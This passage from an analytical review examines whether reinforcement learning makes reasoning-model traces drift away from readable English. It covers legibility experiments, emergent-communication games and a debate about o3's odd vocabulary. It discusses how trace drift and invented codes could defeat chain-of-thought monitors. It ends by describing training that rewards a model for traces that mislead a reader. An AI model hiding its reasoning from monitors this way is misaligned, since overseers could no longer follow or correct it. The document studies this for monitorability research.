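$$D_{KL}\big(P(z,y)\,\|\,\pi(z,y)\big) = D_{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid z)\big)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of human language, and the formula omits the prompt $x$ for brevity. Only the first term on the right concerns the trace, and it is zero throughout the example of the careful model. If developers limited only that term, the proof would fail, because a model could in principle write traces exactly as people do and still always answer correctly.

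A real model's answer usually follows from its trace, so a more accurate model would have to stop writing the human traces that contain mistakes. Reward therefore conflicts with closeness to human text, but the model departs from that text by making fewer human errors. A proof that its traces must also become less readable would need a further reason why readable traces limit accuracy.

The proof that RLVR sets no bound on drift has a similar weakness. Sullivan and Koller chose the trace that people are least likely to write, but the calculation works for any single trace. If they had chosen a standard textbook solution, the model would write the same clear English every time, and its drift would still be unbounded because it would have stopped writing everything else. Their choice does show that the reward would not penalize an unreadable trace. So the theorem supports the claim that drift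 into unreadable text is possible, but the infinite drift it derives could just as well come from a loss of variety.

Neither theorem estimates how much reward a model loses by keeping its traces readable, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the conflict between readability and reward experimentally. The loss may be small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that lost its language consistency when rewarded only for accuracy. A reward for staying in one language restored that consistency without reducing accuracy.

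### What could move the writer

The disputed step is whether training moves the writer towards unreadable text. Suppose a model writes eight traces for one question and four of them reach the right answer. GRPO then scores each correct trace +1 and each wrong one −1. If a useless filler word appears in two correct traces and two wrong ones, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. If by chance it appears in three correct traces and one wrong one, training makes it more likely. These chance imbalances tend to even out over many questions, so a word that has no effect on success has no steady tendency to spread, though its frequency can change at random.

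Whole solutions behave differently from filler words, because a correct solution succeeds every time the model writes it. Lochab and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each solution has its own adjustable score. For two correct solutions, with $y_1$ currently more likely than $y_2$, they calculate the expected effect of one update as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K \big(\pi(y_1 \mid x) - \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

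where $K$ is the number of responses sampled for each question, $A^+$ is the score that each correct response receives, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The right-hand side is positive, so the more likely solution pulls further ahead. The model samples it more often, and each sample gets the same reinforcement.

In their simulation, the policy could produce three correct outputs and several wrong ones. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, training concentrated on whichever one got ahead by chance. When one started out more likely, that one won. Training could therefore produce an arbitrary code if the writer had no initial preference. But a pretrained model gives ordinary sentences a much higher probability than gibberish, so the same process should usually favour ordinary sentences. A garbled solution with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear in a group of 16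 responses only about 0.016% of the time, and training cannot reinforce a response that the model never samples. However, a real network uses the same weights for all its responses, so training on one question can change the wording of responses to another, which this analysis leaves out.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a second, more direct reason to doubt that traces will move far. It argues that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the model it started from. Suppose a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time. Discarding its wrong responses and scaling up the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1 gives the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the original, $\ln 4$ or about 1.39. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised mathematical conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the closest always-correct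 model that the network can represent.

The correct traces in this example keep their relative frequencies, whereas in the analysis by Lochab and colleagues the most common one becomes more frequent relative to the others. In both cases, a rare, garbled trace has no advantage over a common, readable one that works equally well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They rewarded only success and added no KL penalty. As the models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more. To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science questions. The two methods that used the model's own samples kept it closer to the original than the two that used text from elsewhere,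 whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own samples.

These findings seem to contradict Sullivan and Koller, who prove a bound on drift for supervised fine-tuning but none for RLVR. Both can be right, because Shenfeld and colleagues describe where training tends to end up, while Sullivan and Koller describe the furthest it could go. The two papers also measure different distances. Shenfeld and colleagues measure from the original model, whose language may already be odd. They tested what models remembered, but not whether people could follow the traces. In the example above, the closest model that is always right gives wrong answers zero probability. Its drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's definition, even though the original model already wrote all of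 its traces.

The language of reasoning traces sometimes changes greatly during training. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) used GRPO to train multilingual models on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. The traces reverted to the dominant language of pretraining even when the prompt was in another language. This is poor evidence for a move away from human language altogether, because the models shifted towards their strongest language, as one would expect if training reinforces what is already likely.

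*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the mentoring programme SPAR, reports results closer to what the argument predicts. The researchers trained models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and several training setups led to high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens in the traces, especially at high temperatures, where the model picks unlikely tokens more often. One plausible explanation is that a high temperature brings rare tokens into successful traces, where training reinforces them along with the useful words. But DeepSeek-R1 often writes illegible traces itself, so the models may already have had some of this tendency.

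### The experiment on novel tasks

Sullivan and Koller accept that reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its starting point. They hypothesise that drift depends on whether the task is new to the model. If the base model can already solve the task, training only has to make existing solutions more frequent (behaviour sharpening), and the language can stay as it was. If the model has to discover new behaviour, new uses of language may arise as a side effect, because the reward does not discourage them.

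The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, using base versions of three small models from different developers (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). Base models have only been pretrained, so earlier fine-tuning could not affect the results. The problems are easy for large models but hard for some of these, which let the researchers imitate a difficult new task with little compute.

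After searching for good training settings, they trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning, changing only the random seed, for a total of 30 runs. For RLVR they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and limited responses to 256 tokens.

After answering a question, the untrained models tended to invent further questions and answer those too. The reward depended only on the last answer, so a model could solve the real problem and still get nothing. Sullivan and Koller therefore also recorded how often the first answer was right. This helped to separate sharpening from discovery, because a model with many correct first answers could greatly increase its reward just by learning to stop.

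They measured legibility with their answer-guessing test, cutting each trace off at ten points, from the start to 90% of its length. The three readers were small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. A guess counted if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

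The table gives the accuracies and the differences in legibility. A negative difference means readers did worse on the RLVR traces than on the supervised ones.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Correct before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Correct after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
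| Difference for outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Difference for outside readers, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference for other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Difference for other runs, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The legibility figures are areas under a curve that covers all the cut-off points, so −0.24 does not mean 24 percentage points. The rows "at similar accuracy" compare saved models from the two kinds of training that solved about the same share of problems. This comparison is needed because supervised fine-tuning produced more accurate Llama and Gemma models, and more accurate models might write clearer traces. The differences for outside readers remained in this comparison, which is good evidence that accuracy alone does not explain them.

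If a response counts as correct when either its first or last answer is right, Qwen could already solve 61% of the problems before RLVR, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Its RLVR traces were as legible as its supervised ones. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% on the same measure and had much more to learn, and their RLVR traces were less legible. Sullivan and Koller predicted this pattern.

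For Llama and Gemma, models from different RLVR runs were also worse at reading each other's traces than models from different supervised runs. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer could not count on a second model with the same training to interpret the first model's traces.

### How well the experiment supports the hypothesis

The main weakness is that the experiment compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning rather than with the base model. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate clear worked solutions, so it may have made their traces more legible than before. If, on an invented scale of legibility, the base model's traces scored 50, the supervised model's 60 and the RLVR model's 50, the experiment would show a deficit for RLVR even though RLVR had not changed legibility. Sullivan and Koller do not report the natural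 baseline, which is the legibility of the base model's own traces up to its first answer.

The comparison between runs has the same weakness. All the supervised runs of a model imitated the same worked solutions, so they should read each other's traces well whatever happened under RLVR. The instruction-tuned readers may also have been trained on many solutions in the style of GSM8K, which would make the supervised traces easier for them to complete.

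The test may also measure how early the calculations appear in a trace. One problem is to find how many DVDs Billy sold to eight customers. The supervised Llama trace has a multiplication in its first sentence. The RLVR trace begins, "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8", and then restates another fact before the first calculation. A reader who sees only the opening of each trace will find the supervised answer easier to guess, although the RLVR trace is in plain English throughout.

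The sample traces do not clearly favour either kind of training. In one problem, Lily has 50 friends, but an RLVR trace from Gemma calculates "Lily's total friends" as 50 + 50 = 100 before reaching the correct combined total. A supervised Gemma trace about a traffic jam contains "10 - 15 = 5 cars" and later "15 - 15 = 5 cars", but also ends with the correct answer. Imitating human solutions did not prevent false equations, which adds to the suspicion that weak mathematics explains some of the odd language.

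The link to novelty depends on only three models, and only Qwen counts as a case of sharpening. Qwen is also the largest of the three and was far better at mathematics from the start. Any of these differences could explain why its traces stayed legible. Sullivan and Koller attribute Gemma's smaller deficit to how rarely it succeeded, since it received little reinforcement and its weights could not move far. This is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis fits low drift on very hard tasks as well as easy ones, so it is difficult to refute with three models and one dataset.

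It is also unclear how new the task was for Llama and Gemma. RLVR can only reinforce correct responses that the model already produces sometimes. Sullivan and Koller had to sample at least 64 responses to each question because correct ones were so rare. A rise from 8% to 23% could therefore be sharpening too, if the base model already had the right solutions at low probability. Accuracy on a single attempt cannot distinguish sharpening from learning new solutions. A better check would be to give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem and see which ones it never solves.

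Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models' traces are far less illegible than some from the most capable models. In later versions of the paper, they plan to add more datasets and an experiment on whether limiting drift lowers the reward. If they are right about novelty, drift will be worst on the tasks where developers most need RLVR, because those tasks have too few worked solutions to imitate.

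## What a strong pretrained starting point changes

The speakers that drifted were small networks trained on little language. Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker, for instance, learned English from about 60,000 captions. A large language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a very large body of human text, including worked solutions and people thinking aloud. One could fairly object that we can learn little from these experiments about a model that already reasons in fluent English.

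But those speakers were pretrained too. Before the game, people understood the captioning model's messages about as well as the artificial listener did. The speaker was fluent within its narrow domain, and training on the game's reward still badly damaged its grammar. The two settings therefore differ in the amount of pretraining, and the objection holds only if more pretraining changes the outcome. More pretraining could change it in at least three ways, one of which makes unreadable traces more likely.

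### A readable start, useful habits and odd human text

The first effect of pretraining is that the model starts out readable. If training changes the wording at random, a model that begins in fluent English has to drift further before people can no longer follow it. This delays the problem but does not stop the drift. Base models' initial output is also messier than the objection assumes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models mathematics problems without any example solutions in the prompt. The responses were often badly formatted or nonsensical, although with enough samples some were correct.

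Pretraining also gives a model habits that already earn reward. The captioning speaker's habits were only partly useful, because an accurate description of one picture may not distinguish it from another. A large language model has learned from text in which people work through sums, check a step and start again. If these habits solve a problem in some attempts, training can raise the reward by making them more frequent, without changing the wording much.

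The third effect can make traces harder to read. Human text includes private notes, jargon and conversations that switch between languages, and a large model can imitate all of it. A pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn gives an example in the LessWrong discussion of strange traces. One English trace contained the Chinese characters 也不知到, which make no sense together. The phrase 也不知道 ("also don't know") would fit, and its last character is pronounced the same way. People who type Chinese by sound easily pick the wrong character. A model does not type, so it probably learned the mistake from people typing in a hurry.

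Such a trace may be close to human language by any statistical measure, but a monitor that reads only English cannot follow it. The captioning speaker had not been trained on a comparable range of unusual text, so it could become unreadable only by misusing English.

### How closely trained models keep to their starting point

The theorem that policy-gradient training settles on the closest successful model suggests that the first two effects should usually win. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea on a toy task with several correct answers, much as a reasoning trace can be worded in several ways. A small network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, so the reward didn't favor any one of them.

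The researchers first trained the network on a mixture of this task and recognising items of clothing, then on the digits alone. Reinforcement learning damaged the clothing skill less than supervised training on an arbitrary set of correct answers did. The KL divergence from the original network predicted the damage with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.71 in the experiments with language models. Supervised training did better than both when its answers came from the correct distribution closest to the original network. So reinforcement learning protected the old skill by moving the network towards a nearby correct distribution, and any other method that did the same could protect it too.

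This result makes it harder to explain why the small speakers in the old experiments drifted so far. The network in the digit task had three layers, so a tendency to stay close to the starting point does not depend on large-scale pretraining.

One possible reason is that no nearby solution was good enough. The captioning model's ordinary messages failed in many of the harder rounds, so the speaker had to change them to win more. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward for each output, but the reward for a message changed whenever the listener learned. Neither condition is limited to small networks. A large model could face the first on a problem that its ordinary reasoning seldom solves. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of the largest models remains unknown.

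Yue and colleagues approached the question from the side of ability. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts gave the right answer. This measure, called pass@$k$, can reveal solutions that a model seldom writes. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{256} \approx 0.92$$

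The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made existing solutions more frequent (behaviour sharpening) and lost some rare ones.

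Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers also read the reasoning. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that a base model solved at all, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of thought.

These results concern which problems a model can solve. A smaller test in the same paper looks at the text itself, through perplexity, which measures how badly a model $m$ predicts a response $y$ of $T$ tokens:

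$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Researchers sampled 16 responses to each of two 2024 AIME problems from a base model and from its RLVR version, then measured the perplexity of all the responses under the base model. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step, and lower values mean more predictable text. The perplexities of the RLVR responses matched the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so by this measure the RLVR responses were typical of what the base model already wrote.

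This is fairly direct evidence against a large change of language, but it covers only two problems, and a few very strange words can have little effect on the average. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.3 per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.35. If training replaces five of those tokens with ones that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 20,000, the perplexity rises only to about 1.42. Words such as "redwood" or "scoreboard" could therefore acquire a new meaning without changing the average much.

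### When training goes beyond existing habits

If reinforcement learning only sharpened existing habits, a readable base model would be a strong safeguard against drift. Researchers disagree about whether it can do more. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews an argument that reinforcement learning cannot reach any output whose starting probability is exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so this limit rarely applies. In practice, reinforcement learning is limited by how many responses the developers can sample, and a larger budget extends its reach.

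A task family called Manufactoria-HAS provides one of the clearest cases against pure sharpening. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in several stages. If the first result covers the 100 test problems, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, and its average success rate before training was probably below 1 in 4,000. The model may have given correct solutions some probability, but ordinary sampling would hardly ever have found them.

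The length of training may also matter. Liu and colleagues (2025) developed ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, which *RL Grokking Recipe* credits with extending what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the gains continued on some difficult coding tasks and levelled off on others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile such results with those of Yue and colleagues by dividing training into two stages. In the first, training concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow the range of problems a model solves. In the second, longer training encourages exploration and can widen that range again.

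The kind of task may be another reason for the disagreement. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) claims that models that handle images learned new ways to reason about space, on problems where the base model had effectively no valid solutions. It concedes that on language tasks, training may mostly improve efficiency. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a rough consensus that training sharpens what a base model already does well and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability.

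A model's ability and its language can change separately, so none of this shows how its traces will read. A model could discover a new algorithm and explain it in perfect English, or keep solving the same problems while its vocabulary shifts. OLMo-3's use of "wait" shifted by different amounts depending on whether supervised fine-tuning had come first, so the starting point can affect wording in ways that pass@$k$ would not measure.

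Pretraining probably protects least against drift on problems that the base model almost never solves. The few successful traces on those problems strongly influence training, which reinforces any odd wording in them along with the solution. Sullivan and Koller's small experiment on novelty is consistent with this but cannot confirm it. Most of the reassuring measurements come from modest training runs on familiar mathematics.

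### Language models in the old games

Another way to study the prior is to keep the communication game and replace the small networks with large language models. Several groups have done this, but their agents mostly learn from examples and messages in the prompt, with their weights fixed. These experiments therefore change the method of learning as well as the prior.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, gave two copies of Llama 3 70B a vocabulary of invented words, such as "watopo", for groups of coloured shapes. The copies took turns naming a group for the other to pick out. They succeeded about 70% of the time in the first round, compared with 25% for guessing. Over four rounds the words became more regular. In one simulation, "ginu" came to mean a particular shape and "pepi" the number two, so "ginupepi" meant two of that shape.

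The experiment shows how a model's habits change a code when nothing ties it to human usage, although this was not language drift in the strict sense because the invented words were not English. Those habits made the code more orderly, but in ways that differed from what people do. The words grew longer with use, whereas people's messages usually get shorter. One word, "ginupepi", also referred to blue, orange and green shapes.

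When Kouwenhoven and colleagues passed the vocabularies through eight generations of agents, the words became easier for the models to learn, but the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. The researchers suspect that there was too little pressure on the models to be understood, and that always choosing the most likely token encouraged repetition.

Agents that can already use English seem to drift from it only when given a reason. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), people who played a repeated picture game settled on short labels such as "arms-up guy", which rarely exceeded seven tokens. The models kept producing full descriptions, and the phrases they reused ran to 30 tokens or more. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models did form efficient conventions when both success and message cost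 counted. The paper's own experiments produced more efficient variants of language by asking for them in the prompt.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when strong models abandon English. Two agents have to treat an imaginary cube-shaped alien. One sees the symptoms and can act on the alien, while the other has a table of treatments that changes each round. Their messages are limited to either 2,000 or 150 characters per round. In half the runs, they can also discuss past rounds in a separate channel with no character limit.

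The researchers ran this game 120 times with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. With a budget of 2,000 characters, the agents kept to English and succeeded in 92% of rounds. With a budget of 150 characters and a chance to discuss, they often invented codes. One message read "@L12gA", which stood for a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The average perplexity of the messages under GPT-2, an older language model, was about 1,700 with the small budget and discussion, compared with 320 with the large budget and no discussion. Agents with the small budget and no discussion generally failed.

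The result with the large budget supports the objection from pretraining. Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker lost its English even though it was not penalized for using words, whereas these agents kept theirs under the same condition. But a fluent model that keeps its English through 15 rounds of conversation might still lose it over many thousands of weight updates.

However, more capable models may be better able to leave English when something rewards them for it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, which under the small budget stayed close to English and failed every round. Only the stronger models could design a code, agree on it and use it for combinations they had not tried before. These models worked out their codes in deliberate discussion, so a monitor that could read the discussion could presumably learn the code, but drift during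 training leaves no such record.

### How a style passes from one model to the next

Most new reasoning models no longer start from human text alone. Developers often take traces that an earlier model wrote, keep those with correct answers, and train the next model to imitate them. They may do this in supervised fine-tuning or in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses selected text. The new model then begins reinforcement learning with its predecessor's habits.

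A standard identity shows why the style comes along with the reasoning. If the earlier model $\pi_T$ writes the traces and the new model $\pi_S$ imitates them, the average loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\big[-\log \pi_S(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + D_{KL}\big(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S\big)$$

The first term on the right depends only on how varied the earlier model's traces are, so training the new model can reduce only the second term, the distance between the two models. That distance covers every token, including filler and words with private meanings. If the old traces are full of "overshadow", the new model lowers its loss by writing it about as often. Keeping only traces with correct answers will not remove the word if it is equally common in correct and incorrect traces.

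Experiments show that a model can learn a lot by imitating another model's outputs. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the trained version solved more problems no matter how many attempts the models were given. They conclude that imitation, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, can introduce new patterns of reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it reached the same balance between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. The text a model learned from seems to have mattered more than the training method.

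A model may even adopt a code it could not have invented. In the alien game, the researchers swapped Llama-3.3-70B into a team that already used a code devised by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama could see earlier messages and actions, but not the discussion in which the team agreed on the code. Its success rate was low on average but rose as it saw more rounds, and some runs went reasonably well.

Reinforcement learning has been found to stay near its starting point, but that starting point can move when models inherit changes from their predecessors. Suppose each round of training doubles the frequency of a word and the next model inherits the new frequency. After five generations the word is 32 times as common, although no single run changed the frequency very much. A model can inherit a readable style in the same way, so its traces may be clear because a developer worked on the readability of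 its predecessors' traces.

### The dispute over what is normal

The LessWrong discussion is largely about how to interpret such histories. The pseudonymous writers 1a3orn and nostalgebraist think that o3 is an outlier. But Bronson Schoen, who worked on the 2025 paper about scheming, thinks that words will change their meanings under outcome-based training unless developers act to prevent it.

Nostalgebraist found no traces as strange as o3's in other model families, and thinks a trace's readability depends on the model's starting point and messy details of its training rather than on the demand for capability. If o3's style were the default result of training, another developer using a simple recipe should have produced it by now. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a recipe close to that, and nostalgebraist considers even its traces more readable than o3's.

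1a3orn thinks that mid-training largely sets the style of the chain of thought, and that o3's repetitions are a defect that better training would remove while also improving performance. 1a3orn accepts that "watchers" might become a term for graders, but says that a few new terms do not make a new language.

Schoen agrees with that last point, but is concerned about semantic drift, which can mislead a monitor even if most of the trace is English. Schoen has never predicted an alien language or endless loops. The evidence Schoen cites for drift is the changing terms in o3 before its safety training, DeepSeek's own report that R1-Zero was hard to read, and Jose's finding of nonsensical phrases in several models. Schoen thinks easy remedies probably exist, so the disagreement is about what happens without them.

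The two views are hard to separate in the case of Anthropic's Claude models. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded or penalised traces in earlier models and stopped doing so with Claude 4.5. The later models still learned from the earlier models' traces before reinforcement learning began. Graders also saw the traces by accident in some training episodes for several recent models. Schoen concludes that every Claude model has had substantial training on its traces, directly or indirectly. Nostalgebraist sees the inherited style as a good starting point that led later training towards readable traces.

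Whether Claude counts against the default claim depends on the question. If we are forecasting what commercial models will write, learning from a predecessor's clean traces is an ordinary part of training, so Claude does count against the claim. That learning can also be seen as a measure against drift, which makes it a confounder when we want to know what outcome rewards do on their own. Claude provides little evidence on that question.

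Training on traces does not always make them more readable, either. Schoen blames o3's extreme repetition on its safety training, which included training it to imitate chosen traces. Nostalgebraist therefore objects to the assumption that hidden training explains every model with readable traces. Schoen replies that imitating examples and rewarding a trace's style are different kinds of pressure, so a failure of one is little evidence about the other.

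OpenAI's own comparisons show no steady trend. Figures in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card imply about 55 tokens in non-Latin scripts per 10,000 tokens of trace, compared with one or two each for GPT-5 and a version of GPT-5.2. The rise counts against any simple claim that newer models write cleaner traces, but it is weak evidence for Schoen's view because the foreign words often kept their usual meanings.

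METR's published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of o3's odd vocabulary, such as "illusions". 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on o3's traces, and another participant suggests that all three share a base model. If either is right, the three models are closer to one observation than to three. The readable models that nostalgebraist cites may not be independent evidence either, since some of their developers may have trained on each other's outputs.

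Each side accuses the other of holding a view that no evidence could change, and both are partly right. Schoen can attribute any readable trace to undisclosed training, and the other side can attribute any strange trace to a poor starting point or a bug. As long as outsiders cannot check these explanations, neither view rules out any kind of trace.

Full training records would make it possible to test these views against each other. Schoen's view would be seriously weakened if several developers documented long outcome-based training, with no direct or inherited pressure on the traces, and the words kept their ordinary meanings. Nostalgebraist's would be seriously weakened if unrelated models with different starting points all developed traces like o3's under those conditions. 1a3orn predicts that a model with a clean start and sound training should reason at least as well in readable language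 as in o3's style. This is the riskiest of the three predictions because it also concerns performance.

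## When the writer and the reader are the same model

In the picture game and the translation game, one network wrote a message and another had to act on it. In a reasoning model, the same weights write the trace and read it as the model works towards its answer. Some of the drift in the picture game came from the listener learning private meanings, so it matters whether something similar can happen inside a single model.

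One prediction is that a reasoning model should drift less than two networks that both keep learning, because it reads its own writing and has no second network to form a convention with. Two networks can settle on any convention that works for both, as when "Mike has a hat" came to pick out one of two pictures it described equally well.

The opposite prediction is that nothing will resist drift. A frozen listener holds the speaker close to English because messages that it misreads earn nothing. In a reasoning model, the reader changes whenever the writer does. For a trace $z$ and an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the quantity that training raises after a success has two parts:

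$$\log \pi(z, y \mid x) = \log \pi(z \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Raising the first part makes the model more likely to write that trace, and raising the second makes it more likely to give that answer after reading the trace. In the trace where "the cost of the dog" meant the cost of grooming it, rewarding the response makes the model more likely both to write the odd phrase and to give the right answer after reading it.

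Both predictions are too simple. The picture-game speakers drifted somewhat even with a frozen listener, so removing the partner eliminates only one cause of drift. Shared weights also somewhat resist drift, because the model uses the same weights to read its questions. If "dog" came to mean grooming everywhere, the model would misunderstand questions about dogs. The speaker in the picture game lacked this constraint because it never had to read anything. But the protection is incomplete, since a model can learn that a word means one thing in a trace and another in a question, as people do with jargon.

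### The two parts of the loss

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, give a more exact way to think about this. They studied Lewis games, the family of signalling games to which the referential game belongs. In their main version, the listener has to reconstruct an object $x$ from a message $m$. They prove that the loss the two agents share splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[D_{KL}\big(\rho^{*}(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)\right]$$

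The first term, the information loss, measures how much uncertainty about the object would remain for an ideal listener $\rho^{*}$, who knows exactly how often the speaker uses each message for each object. The second, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual listener $\rho$ is from that ideal.

Suppose the object is equally likely to be a pencil or a cup. If the speaker sends "ba" for both, even an ideal listener has to guess, and the information loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the speaker sends "ba" for the pencil and "du" for the cup, the information loss is zero. If the listener still assigns 80% probability to the right object each time, the co-adaptation loss is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22.

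The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation loss. The speaker can reduce both losses, by making its messages less ambiguous or by choosing ones the listener already understands. Rita and colleagues point out that the pressure to choose such messages weakens as the listener approaches the ideal.

Putting both agents into one network does not remove either term of the loss. A network that sends "ba" for pencils does not automatically interpret "ba" as pencils, because naming and interpreting are different tasks. In a reasoning model the information term does disappear, but because the model can see the question. The cost of Sarah's notebooks and pens follows from the question alone, so an ideal reader with unlimited time to compute would not need a trace. The whole loss is then the second term, the gap between this model and an ideal reader.

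Only the fit between the text and its reader carries over from the emergent-communication experiments. A trace is useful because the model often cannot get from a question to the answer in one step. As long as the model still makes mistakes, training favours text that this model can use. At first that is probably ordinary English, which it learned to read in pretraining. But the loss does not measure whether any other reader can use the text, and the text that the model uses best may change.

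In the experiments by Rita and colleagues, the co-adaptation term was also the part of the loss that overfitted. The agents started with no language and described objects that had six attributes with ten possible values each. They trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects. The information loss soon fell to almost zero, even for objects outside the training set. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, because the listener had become too specialised.

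The researchers then changed how the listener learned. Usually, it trains continuously alongside the speaker. In the alternative, they reset it after each update to the speaker and retrained it only until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. To compare the resulting languages, they trained a fresh listener on each. It recovered 58% of the attributes of new objects with the language from continuous training, and 95% with the language from the resets. The second language was also more systematic, with similar objects getting more similar messages. Standard methods for reducing overfitting also helped when applied to the listener, though less than the resets, and did not bring similar gains when applied to the speaker.

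A reasoning model resembles the continuously trained listener because its ability to read is never reset. This supports the prediction that nothing will resist drift. But the comparison is loose, because these listeners learned to read from 4,000 objects, while a pretrained model can already read almost anything people write.

The experiments also suggest that having a partner can improve a language. When the researchers removed the co-adaptation term from the speaker's loss, so that the speaker no longer had to suit its listener, the language generalised worse by about 15 percentage points. Having to be understood by another agent helped give the language structure, and a reasoning model has no such reader unless developers add one to its training.

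### Writing and reading that change together

In emergent-communication research, the obverter method ties an agent's speech to its own understanding. Before speaking, the agent considers how it would interpret each possible message as a listener, and sends the one it would interpret correctly. An agent that understood only English would therefore speak English. But the method does nothing to stop the agent's understanding from drifting away from human usage. A reasoning model writes without this check, so any link between how it writes and how it reads has to come from training.

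In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report an experiment that shows such a link. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to multiply four-digit numbers after writing meaningless filler. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, whose filler was drawn at random from 17 kinds, such as lists of animals and the digits of pi. The training credited only the answer tokens, so it never directly rewarded the choice of filler.

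Within about 30 steps, the model had nonetheless settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Training the model to answer had changed the filler it wrote beforehand, because the same weights produce both. With filler, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts was only about one percentage point higher than without it. So shared weights can produce strong preferences between words even when the choice hardly affects success. This result comes from one model on an artificial task, but the mechanism does not depend on the words being filler.

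The same researchers also produced something close to a private code. They trained the model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it for being right while its trace misled the original, untrained model:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - P_{\text{base}}(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{trace})$$

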